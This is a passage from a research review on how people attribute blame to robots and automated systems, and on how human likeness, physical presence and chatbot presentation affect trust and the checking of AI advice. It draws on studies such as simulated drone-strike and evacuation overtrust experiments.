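Participants then marked a list of adjectives as true or false of the robot. Those who believed that a person was controlling it ascribed more social traits to it, both good ("friendly") and bad ("rude"). The robot's appearance did not significantly affect these answers. Crowell and colleagues suggest that participants saw the robot as a kind of interface and were describing its supposed operator, which they call "indirect agency". The effect was modest (p = .02), and the researchers did not ask participants whom they had in mind, but the explanation is plausible because people usually attribute rudeness on a phone call to the caller, not the telephone.

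In another test, participants ranked 14 traits by how well they applied to the robot, and human traits such as "thoughtful" and "jealous" ranked higher for PeopleBot than for the humanoid Nao. Crowell and colleagues think Nao's small size may have made it look like a toy. A simpler explanation is that Nao may just have looked nimble. The other seven traits included "agile", "energetic" and "muscular", and because participants had to rank all 14 against each other, ranking these higher for Nao meant ranking the human traits lower.

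The remote-control result is more interesting for oversight. Participants may have focused on a person rather than the machine because they had heard there was one. But owners of home robots rarely hear much about the people behind the robots.

### Blaming a machine

People sometimes hold a robot responsible for harm. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie then wrongly judged that the participant had not done well enough in a game to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% attributed at least some moral accountability to the robot. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more accountable than they would a vending machine.

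The comparison with a vending machine suggests that people blame some machines more than others. But Robovie, unlike a vending machine, also talked, moved about and made a judgement about the participant, so the experiment cannot show how much its human shape contributed. To measure that, Kahn and colleagues would have needed a second group who were denied the prize by the same voice coming from a speaker.

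*“Warning!” Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this comparison. Participants watched a simulated ride in a self-driving car that began to overtake a bus at a stop. A pedestrian stepped out in front of the bus, contrary to the UK Highway Code, and the car could not stop in time. In some versions, a Nao robot appeared to sit on the dashboard and turned its head to the passenger when it spoke. Other versions had the same voice but no robot. The assistant spoke in the first person ("I am looking for opportunities to overtake"), spoke impersonally, or said nothing. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they blamed the autonomous system that controlled the car, and how much they blamed the pedestrian.

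The first experiment, with 296 participants, found no effect of the robot on blame. People blamed the car less when the assistant spoke impersonally than when it was silent. Some of their comments suggested that the assistant had sounded too eager to overtake, so the researchers made it more cautious for the second experiment, which had 199 participants. This time, people blamed the car more when the humanoid was silent than when it spoke, and more than when there was neither a robot nor speech. Average blame in the silent-robot group was almost 80. In the third experiment, 192 participants first saw the car deal safely with four stopped buses, and neither the robot nor its speech significantly affected blame after the accident.

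The silent-robot result appeared in only one of the three experiments and could be due to chance. Wallbridge and colleagues suggest that people took the robot's silence for a technical failure. Another possibility is that passengers expect something with a face to warn them. The researchers had predicted that a humanoid on the dashboard would protect the car from blame, but it did not do so in any of the experiments.

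All the participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that a Prolific sample differed substantially from a nationally representative one. This is a reason to distrust the average levels of blame, but it matters less for the comparisons between groups, because participants were randomly assigned to them.

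### When the nearest person takes the blame

Outside the laboratory, there is often a human to blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of a complex automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, even if the operator had little control over it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe this. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame.

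One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. Elish argues that this focus leaves out how the automation had shaped the pilots' job, for instance by giving them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

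The same could happen in home care. Suppose Guangzhou's meter model fails to raise an alert and an old man lies on his bathroom floor for two days. His daughter may well ask why the neighbourhood worker who used to knock on the door didn't come, since she knows him and he lives nearby. But the worker may have stopped his regular visits because of the model, and he can't see whether it is working properly.

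Elish's argument is based on case histories, which can show how an operator comes to be blamed but not how often this happens. They also do not test whether the machine's form affects who is blamed. If a robot were standing beside the bathroom door, the daughter might direct some of her anger at it instead of the worker, or she might blame the worker for leaving her father with a robot.

### When there is no agent to see

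When there is no human operator, blame seems to spread to other parties. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (2024) compared judgements of accidents involving human drivers and self-driving cars. People put a lot of blame on others connected with the accident, such as the car company or even the victim, when the car was self-driving but not when a human was driving. This is apparently because a self-driving car has no driver to blame.

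People also blame machines that have no face or voice. In Wallbridge and colleagues' first experiment, average blame on the car ranged from about 50 to almost 70 across all versions, including the one with no robot and no speech. The pedestrian, who had broken the rules, received slightly less.

A self-driving car is easy to notice, though, and the researchers had told everyone that it was driving itself. Systems in homes and online services are often hard to notice and not explained to their users. In the home and online cases, nobody first blamed the company that had built the system. The Facebook users who did not know about the filter blamed their friends. The Minnesotan whose Nest stopped learning knew about the learning but could not see why it had stopped, and he assumed that he had broken it. The woman in Michigan blamed nobody for several days because she did not know that she was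 cooling an empty house.

Blame can go to the operator, the firm, the user, a bystander or nobody, and what people know about the system probably matters more than whether it has a face. Comparing a crash with a missing post is imperfect, because a crash is far more serious and people look harder for someone to blame when somebody is hurt. An experiment could provide clearer evidence by keeping the harm the same and changing only whether participants learn that an AI system was involved.

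### Scrutiny or an excuse

One view is that seeing an AI system as an agent helps oversight. People who think that something decided to turn off their heating may ask why, complain, and watch it more closely next time. Two findings fit this view. Gray and colleagues found a link between agency and deserved punishment, and Pauketat and colleagues' participants perceived a greater threat after reading about an autonomous AI. But being told that the AI was autonomous had no effect on those participants' support for regulating AI.

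The opposing view is that treating an AI as an agent gives the people who built and run it an excuse. If "the robot made a mistake", nobody has to ask who tested it or decided to sell it. The public may be somewhat open to this excuse. A strong majority of Dreksler and colleagues' respondents agreed that an AI system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. The question was hypothetical, and people can hold both a machine and its maker responsible. But Colombatto and Fleming's respondents already credited ChatGPT with some consciousness, and a researcher on that study, quoted by the University of Waterloo, linked consciousness to the abilities that moral responsibility requires, such as forming plans and acting intentionally.

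The excuse works only if blaming the machine reduces blame for the people behind it. The experiments show little sign of such a trade-off. In Wallbridge and colleagues' second experiment, the silent humanoid increased blame on the car without significantly reducing blame on the pedestrian, and in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* participants blamed the car company heavily precisely when a machine was driving. But participants who rate each party on a separate scale can blame all of them heavily. A court that divides up damages cannot do this, nor can a manager who has to choose between disciplining a care worker and cancelling a supplier's contract. Wallbridge and colleagues also did not ask about the manufacturer, so their results don't show whether participants would have blamed the company less for a car with a robot on the dashboard.

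## Trust in robots: human likeness and physical presence

People usually blame a robot for bad advice after they have relied on it. Deciding how far to rely on a system is the third step of oversight, and two features of a robot might affect that decision. One is human likeness, which can lie in a face, a voice, gestures or a way of talking. The other is physical presence, meaning that the robot is in the room. They are easy to confuse because a humanoid robot in a kitchen has both. But an animated humanoid on a screen has only human likeness, and the Stretch robot in New Hampshire, which resembles a coat rack, is physically present but not very humanlike.

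An experiment that compares a humanoid robot with a chatbot changes human likeness and physical presence at the same time, so a manufacturer can't use the results to decide which one to pay for.

### How much human likeness raises trust

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) put the results of 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, on a common scale and averaged them. On average, people trusted more humanlike robots more, by 0.73 standard deviations (d = 0.73). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within a group. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who met the more humanlike robot trusted it more than about 77% of the people who met the less humanlike one trusted theirs.

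Human likeness had no consistent effect on how well people performed their tasks or how safe they felt with the robot. People may therefore trust a humanlike robot more without working any better with it, which is a concern for oversight because it depends on how well people perform.

The studies' results also differed by much more than chance would explain (high heterogeneity). Some robots chatted with people and others assisted with industrial work, and human likeness helped most consistently when the robot's job was social. The average of 0.73 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular robot. Physical presence did not explain the differences in the overall effect, which pools trust with other outcomes such as liking.

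A newer meta-analysis found a much smaller effect on trust. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, combined 44 results from 4,147 participants and found an average correlation of 0.14 to 0.17. This corresponds to a d of about 0.3, less than half of Roesler and colleagues' figure. The correlation is 0.14 if nine of the results, which the original papers described only as "not significant", are counted as zero, and 0.17 if they are left out.

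Xu and colleagues also compared different humanlike features. Appearance correlated least with trust (0.10 to 0.12), followed by a human-sounding voice (0.13). The correlation was 0.22 for humanlike language and 0.20 to 0.31 for movement, so how a robot talks and moves seems to matter more than how it looks. But Xu and colleagues left out studies that measured trust only through behaviour, so these figures reflect what people said about robots, not whether they checked them.

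*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) drew on 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between anthropomorphism and trust. All three meta-analyses found a positive effect, but its size differed between them.

Individual experiments can easily miss a small effect. *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots* (Wittmann, 2024) had 65 people do assembly work in a virtual factory with either a mechanical-looking robot or a humanlike version of it. Trust rose in both groups during the work but did not differ significantly between them. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a difference of 0.73, but would usually miss one of 0.3.

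Making a robot more humanlike may also backfire. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but that liking drops when the resemblance is close but imperfect and the robot seems creepy. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Karl MacDorman and colleagues combined 72 studies and found a large negative emotional reaction to such figures (g = 1.01, on nearly the same scale as d). *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, found that liking rose from low to medium human likeness. They could not test for the drop because researchers had rarely used very humanlike robots, and a third of the ratings were of a single model, the small, toylike Nao.

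People can dislike a robot without distrusting it. Someone might find an android nurse creepy and still accept its reading of her blood pressure. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the uncanny valley and trust, found that most studies measured trust through ratings and involved little real-time interaction. It is therefore unclear whether people would check a creepy robot's work more carefully.

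### What being in the room adds

The evidence for the benefits of physical presence looked fairly strong ten years ago. Jamy Li's *The benefit of being physically present* surveyed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive when they shared a room with people than when they appeared on a screen. People also liked them better and performed better with them. Li considered the direction of each result but not its size, so the survey does not show how much difference presence makes.

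*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) averaged effect sizes only from studies that compared the same type of robot in person and on a screen or in virtual reality. Physical presence made no significant difference to how humanlike the robot seemed, how much people felt they were with a social being, or how engaged they were.

Physical presence may still have an effect. Between 64% and 79% of the variation in the results came from something other than chance, so presence may matter in only some situations. The average correlation for the sense of being with a social being was −0.12, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.16, so a moderate effect is possible. Esterwood and colleagues also did not analyse trust. Their findings weaken the argument that presence raises trust by making a robot seem more humanlike or more of a companion,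 but people might trust a robot in the room for other reasons.

Physical presence could also strengthen the effect of a robot's humanlike features, but the meta-analyses contradict each other. In Xu and colleagues' data, humanlike features raised trust more when the robot was physically present. Zhou and colleagues found larger effects for agents without a physical body and for remote interactions. The results probably conflict because both teams compared separate studies. Researchers who bring a robot into a laboratory tend to give people different tasks from those who put a chatbot online, and the tasks may explain the difference. An experiment that changes only the robot's presence provides better evidence.

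### Random advice about simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran such an experiment with 135 university students. The students played drone operators who had to kill enemy fighters and spare civilians. To make them take this seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike.

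In each of 12 rounds, a student saw eight grey aerial photographs on a wall for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph was marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed. The student answered again, heard the robot's reaction, and decided whether to fire a missile. Students did not find out during the task whether their answers were right.

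About half of the students saw RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, standing two metres from their table. The others saw a life-size projection with the same speech, gestures and facial expressions. In both versions, the robot told the students that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. It turned towards the photographs as if looking at them, although it could not process images. It disagreed with them in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right.

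Students changed their answer in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, but almost never when it agreed. In 61.9% of disagreements, their decision about whether to fire the missile went against their first judgement. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely above chance, when the robot disagreed. They switched from "enemy" to "civilian" more readily than the reverse, so they may have been less likely to follow bad advice to kill than bad advice to hold fire.

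The students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than the projection (4.09 against 3.86 on a five-point scale), but it had no more influence on their answers, their confidence or their use of the missile.

The robot was guessing, so it disagreed with the students half the time, but a student would find this suspicious only if she knew how good she was at the task. If she were guessing too, even a perfect robot would disagree with her half the time. The students' average confidence was only 55 out of 100, so many of them may have put the disagreements down to their own mistakes. At their true accuracy, a perfect robot would have disagreed in three or four of the 12 rounds instead of six, but they had no way of finding this out. They couldn't check the robot's advice, whether or not it was physically in the room.

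### Unusual requests from a robot in the room

Holbrook and colleagues had expected the physical robot to have more influence, partly because of an earlier experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011). Participants moved books for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. They greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases. But when it was physically there, they were more likely to throw books in the trash when it directed them to, and they gave it more personal space.

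The two results are compatible if physical presence works mainly through social pressure. A person deciding whether to follow a robot's request to throw away a good book doesn't need information from the robot, and may find it easier to refuse a robot on a screen than one in the room. The students in the drone task could not remember what they had seen and wanted the right answer, which a projected robot can supply as well as a physical one.

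Neither team tested this explanation. Holbrook and colleagues offer another explanation, that RoboThespian's expressive face and gestures may have influenced people so much in both versions that the body could add little. If social pressure is the reason, however, a care robot in someone's kitchen might be no more believable than a smart speaker with the same information, but harder to refuse when it makes a strange request.

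### A humanoid, a talking device and a text box

In their second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues kept the adviser on a screen and varied how humanlike it was. They had 423 Americans do the drone task online, each with one of three advisers. One was the animated humanoid from the first experiment. Another was a motionless device with cameras that spoke in the humanoid's voice and made the same remarks, such as "I don't agree". The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but gave its verdicts only in a text box.

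| Adviser | Answers changed after disagreement | Rated human likeness (1 to 5) | Rated intelligence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that talks | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Device that talks | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Device with text box | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

The humanoid changed people's answers only 2.8 percentage points more often than the text box did. Each participant faced six disagreements, so this amounts to about one extra changed answer for every six people. The talking device changed answers slightly more often than the humanoid, which suggests that any advantage came from conversation rather than from a face or arms. Holbrook and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but their regression table gives the effects a negative sign, which under the coding they describe would mean that the humanlike versions had less influence. They argue that even a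 small effect matters when the decisions are about killing people. That is true if the effect is real, but the much larger problem is that people changed their answers about two-thirds of the time with all three advisers.

Accuracy fell more than in the first experiment. Participants' first answers were right 65.0% of the time, but when the adviser disagreed, their accuracy fell to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because they often gave up correct answers.

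The humanoid did make people doubt themselves a little more when they disagreed with it, but it didn't make its own answer more convincing. People who kept their answer when the humanoid disagreed lost 10.6 points of confidence on average, compared with 7.1 points when the text box disagreed. People who switched to the humanoid's answer gained 2.6 points of confidence, compared with 6.8 points for those who switched to the text box's answer.

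One weakness is that participants saw the humanoid as barely more humanlike than the talking device, and rated all three advisers below the middle of the human-likeness scale. The experiment therefore shows that adding a face and gestures to this voice made little difference, but it doesn't show how people would respond to an adviser they found much more human. The participants were also not soldiers, and the researchers stress that the task did not resemble real military target identification.

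### A car with a name and a robot in a fire

Adding a name and a voice can increase trust in a machine with no humanoid body. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third rode in the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. The third group trusted their car the most, according to their ratings, behaviour and physiological measurements.

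This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that looks matter less than other humanlike features. It also does not conflict much with the drone experiments, because two of Holbrook's advisers talked and even the text-box version began by speaking. But Iris drove competently, so the experiment shows that people are more at ease with a capable car that has a name. It does not show whether they would be slower to notice if such a car drove badly.

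In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would rely on a robot that had already performed badly. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey, but it guided half of them poorly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered the robot, which sometimes led people into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice.

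While the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and found the robot lit up in red, with white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had used to enter. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it lose its way.

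In smaller follow-up studies, people also followed a robot after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. In a version where the robot pointed to a dark room, some participants headed there even though furniture blocked the way, and most did not leave the way they had come.

Human likeness probably doesn't explain people's trust in the robot, which was a moving machine with a sign on its side and pointers for arms. Physical presence is a more plausible explanation, because Georgia Tech mentions earlier simulations in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But those simulations also lacked a realistic emergency, so smoke and time pressure could account for the difference. Robinette and colleagues did not test an illuminated arrow or a loudspeaker in place of the robot, and people might have followed those just as readily.

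A person in an unfamiliar building might reasonably follow an emergency robot, assuming that it is leading them to a safer exit. In real fires, people sometimes ignore a nearby exit and head for a more familiar entrance, a problem that such robots could help solve. The participants' behaviour in the follow-up studies is more worrying, because they could see that something was wrong with the robot's directions.

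### Why people give way

Holbrook and colleagues suspect that human likeness affects trust when it suits the task. Recognising a symbol in a photograph seems to need only a camera, so a face adds little. If the task had been to judge whether a stranger was lying, a robot with expressive eyes might have seemed better qualified than one without them. This could explain why human likeness helped most consistently in social jobs in Roesler and colleagues' data, and why it made no significant difference in Wittmann's virtual factory. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that a humanlike appearance had a stronger effect on trust outside organisational workplaces. But Holbrook's team proposed this explanation after seeing the drone results, and did not vary the task. A proper test would give people the same two robots for both a photograph task and a social one.

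The evidence about uncertainty is more direct. Students who changed their answer had an average initial confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The online participants showed almost the same pattern. People in both experiments were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so their doubts were partly justified. Uncertainty can explain why people deferred so often to every version of the robot, but not why one form would have more influence than another, unless that form makes people doubt themselves.

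People also followed the robot more when they thought it was intelligent. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people gave way at least partly because they believed the robot was competent, and not just to avoid an argument. But participants gave these ratings after the task, when anyone who had just abandoned several of their own answers had a motive to think well of the robot. The students rated the physical robot as more intelligent than the projection but didn't follow it any more often, so a small gain in perceived intelligence does not reliably change behaviour.

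Belief in a machine's competence may be the most important of these influences, because it can apply to any form.

### When more trust helps oversight

Whether people should trust a robot more depends on how its accuracy compares with their own. A student who would be right 72% of the time alone falls to 50% if she always follows a robot that guesses, and rises to 90% if she always follows one that is right 90% of the time. Distrusting the better robot would be a mistake. A name and a pleasant voice help an older man if they persuade him to listen to correct reminders about his medicine.

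But an overseer has to catch the system's errors, and more trust doesn't help her find them. Suppose the student works through 100 photographs with the robot that is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 32 times, with the robot right in about 25 of these cases and the student in about seven. She would miss about seven errors she could have caught if she always deferred to the robot, and keep about 25 mistakes of her own if she never did.

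To do better than the robot alone, she has to work out in which seven cases to trust her own judgement. She could look at the photograph again, consult another source, or learn which kinds of picture the robot tends to get wrong. A friendly face doesn't help her do this. It makes her more likely to defer to the robot in all 32 cases, even if the robot is guessing. A robot's manner could improve her judgement only if it varied with the robot's reliability, for example if the robot sounded hesitant when it was more likely to be wrong.

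## Trust and checking in conversation with AI

A chatbot can express hesitation in words. Its user can question it and look up its claims, which was impossible in Holbrook's drone task because the symbols had already vanished. Conversation should therefore make a system easier to check. But the features that make a chatbot pleasant to use, such as fluent sentences, sympathy and a friendly voice, may also leave people feeling that they don't need to check it. Some researchers have tested this by changing how a chatbot presents its answers and recording whether people accept wrong ones or open the sources.

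### Showing doubt

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing how unsure a chatbot is. They gave 192 US adults eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer that a language model had written in advance. Four of the answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open the links in the answer or search Google in a panel on the same screen, and the researchers logged both.

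One group saw plain answers. Another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into arguments for and against its main claim, with a score for each. The last group saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

None of the displays made people more accurate. People got about 66% of the questions right with plain answers and between 62% and 65% with the displays, and all four groups accepted roughly half of the chatbot's wrong answers. The red shading made people agree with the chatbot slightly more often (73%, against 67% for plain answers). People who saw the diagram checked less, opening links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the plain group, and searching the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The paper gives even lower click rates for the diagram in other places, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

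The people with the diagram seem to have used its scores instead of looking things up. One said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information. But the scores came from the same model as the answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The diagram also made people less sure of their own answers but no less sure of the chatbot's.

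Checking did not always help, either. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right, no better than guessing.

An AI's doubt may be more effective when expressed in words. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal phrase ("there is an uncertainty, but...") had less effect. Speaking in the first person makes a chatbot seem more human, and in this experiment it apparently made the warning more effective.

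Such a warning is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the phrases that OpenAI's GPT-4o used when answering science questions, with the mean probability for each. "I'm confident" had a probability of 0.65 and "I think" had 0.71, although most readers would take "I'm confident" as the stronger claim. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may choose their words better, but users can't easily check whether they do.

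### Explanations and links

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and often links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of each with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answers, some right and some wrong, came with an explanation, links, both or neither.

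Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones, so only links helped people tell good answers from bad. This makes sense because a link can lead to evidence the model did not write, while an explanation comes from the same source as the answer. Kim and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's explanation gives reasons why the answer is supposed to be correct, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at it.

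Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people catch errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Three examples are not many, but they suggest that readers notice contradictions. A wrong explanation that is consistent is more dangerous, because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

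How much links help depends on whether people open them and what they find. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which people rarely clicked on an AI search tool's sources, and another in which such tools often gave inaccurate sources. Villavicencio's participants clicked fairly often, perhaps because the questions were medical and the tools for checking were right in front of them. Someone who asks a smart speaker whether two medicines are safe together has no link to click.

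### Names, emojis and warmth

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz et al., 2025) found that people wrote more to a humanlike chatbot but did not trust it more. The experiment had 3,500 participants in ten countries, who chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food.

In the first of two studies, 1,100 people used the same chatbot. On rating scales, about 68% called it humanlike and 75% called it conscious. But when the researchers asked them to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Far more mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) or how fast it replied (23%).

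The second study used these answers to build chatbots that were more or less humanlike in design and sociability, and tested them on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The humanlike design included a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal writing, and replies that varied in speed and length. The sociable chatbots showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants talked to a chatbot with both sets of features, one of them, or neither.

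People rated the chatbot with both sets 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plain one, and they sent it more messages (d = 0.25). They then chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a trust game with real stakes. The amounts were practically identical for the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). About 600 people used each version, enough to rule out a difference of even 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

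Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think trust stayed the same because the humanlike features did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent. This explanation fits the drone experiments, in which people apparently followed the adviser because they thought it was good at the task.

The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilian participants said they trusted AI more after using a humanlike version, while Japanese participants said they trusted it less after using the version with a humanlike design but no added warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

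This is good evidence that a name and some emojis do not make people more trusting in general, but it is weaker evidence about whether people check what a chatbot tells them. A person might keep her points and still believe what a chatbot says about her medicine. The conversations were also short and about harmless subjects. The researchers did the work at Google, which has its own chatbot and an interest in finding that humanlike design is safe.

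### Where people look on a medical chatbot

*Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (Ouyang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects on trust. Eighty students in Shenzhen viewed 18 still images of a medical chatbot while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. The chatbot's portrait was a photograph of a woman, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon. Its replies either gave medical information alone or added sympathy, for example by saying that the patient's concern was understandable.

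Students trusted the chatbot most when its portrait was a photograph and least when it was an icon. Sympathetic replies increased trust with all three portraits, especially the photograph.

After adjustment for the size of each area on the screen, students looked at the photograph about three times as long as at the icon, and spent 13% less time on the text when the photograph was there. Sympathy did not significantly change how long they looked at the portrait, but increased the time they spent on the text by about a third.

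The students' gaze can't show whether sympathy made them check the advice more carefully or a face made them check it less, because they were not looking for errors and had no means of looking anything up. The sympathetic replies also gave them more to read, adding kind words to the same medical information. In interviews, some students did say that when the portrait was less human, they turned to the text to see whether the information was sufficient and well founded. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the longer reading reflected this kind of caution, but acknowledge that people may also look at a text for longer because they find it engaging or hard to understand. The photograph is still a concern for oversight, since it raised trust while drawing attention away from the advice.

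The conflict with Schimmelpfennig's result probably has a lot to do with method. Each student saw every portrait, so the differences were obvious, and the students had little else on which to base a trust rating. Schimmelpfennig's participants each used one working chatbot and then had to risk something. The medical setting may matter too, since a worried patient has more reason to want a sympathetic reply than somebody chatting about dinner.

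Memory could increase reliance in a similar way, because a chatbot that remembers a user's past troubles may seem to know and care about her. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) note that companion apps remember some of what users share, which helps people feel close to them, and that advice may carry more weight when people treat the system as a friend. Their own study used diaries and interviews with 17 users and did not measure how often anyone followed bad advice. Memory can also improve advice, and a user has good reason to rely more on a chatbot that remembers she is allergic to penicillin. Researchers could test whether memory also makes people careless by planting the same errors in the answers of chatbots with and without it.

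### The same words from a speaker and a robot

*How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement* (Biswas and Murray, 2025) found that people trusted a robot modestly more than a voice assistant. In the study, 71 people played rock-paper-scissors against Amazon's Alexa and against Pepper, a humanoid robot. Average trust was 4.18 for Pepper and 3.87 for Alexa, and the gap in engagement was wider (4.30 and 3.65). If trust depended only on conversation, a robot and a voice assistant that said the same things should be trusted about equally. But Alexa and Pepper are different products, and Pepper also had gestures and expressions. The game also involved no advice that players could check.

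*Seeing eye to eye* (2023) compares an assistant that spoke through a robotic head with a moving face to one that spoke through a Google Home speaker. Thirty-one people, nearly all students, directed a team of robots fighting a simulated fire on an offshore energy platform, with the head in one scenario and the speaker in the other. The assistant reported what was happening and asked for decisions. It had the same voice in both scenarios, and a hidden experimenter chose its lines from the same prepared set.

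Trust scores out of 100 were almost equal, at 83.55 for the robot and 83.02 for the speaker. But when asked at the end which assistant they would trust more in an emergency, 54% of participants chose the robot, 23% the speaker and 23% neither. Asking for a direct comparison may have revealed a preference too slight to affect the scores. Some participants also thought one assistant was faster or understood them better, though they disagreed about which.

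People looked at the robot more and responded faster when it asked them for a decision. The researchers consider the faster responses an improvement in performance, since a fire is urgent, but an overseer who decides faster could also be thinking less. The study found no significant difference in how long the task took or whether the fire was put out, and the researchers did not assess whether the quicker decisions were better.

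In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of body and voice. They recruited 800 people online to watch a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto helping a woman plan a holiday. Otto was either a speaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four voices: a real man's voice, the same voice distorted to sound robotic, an AI-generated voice, or an older and more mechanical synthetic one. The main analysis left out the distorted voice because many viewers complained about it.

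Neither the body nor the voice significantly affected trust in that analysis. The voice changed how human Otto seemed more than the body did, and the robot seemed slightly less human than the speaker. These results fit Holbrook's finding that a talking device swayed people about as much as a humanoid that spoke the same lines.

But Otto always succeeded, and the viewers were only watching someone else's conversation, so they had little reason to doubt Otto. Voice might matter more after a mistake. Haresamudram and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment in which a "smiling" voice increased trust in an artificial agent and sustained it despite evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. This suggests that a cheerful tone can make people slower to start checking, which would be a serious problem for oversight.

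### When readers can see the evidence but cannot use it

Early translation software often produced awkward sentences, which gave readers a reason to suspect the rest. In research from that period, users reacted strongly to awkward translations but were much less sensitive to fluent ones that got the meaning wrong. Language models now write fluently almost all the time, so this warning sign has largely disappeared.

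*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people the original text solves the problem. Its 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers, saw an English passage, a Chinese version and what they believed was an AI translation back into English, though the researchers had prepared the texts in advance. Some saw an easy version, a ChatGPT paraphrase that simplified the passage. Others saw a faithful version, in which a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase dropped. The passages were either simple stories or extracts from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, with sentences averaging 72 words.

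The table gives each version's average quality rating and overlap with the original. Overlap is the number of meaningful words the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Passage | Version | Overlap with original | Rated quality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Easy | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| Simple stories | Faithful | 0.71 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | Easy | 0.14 | 5.21 |
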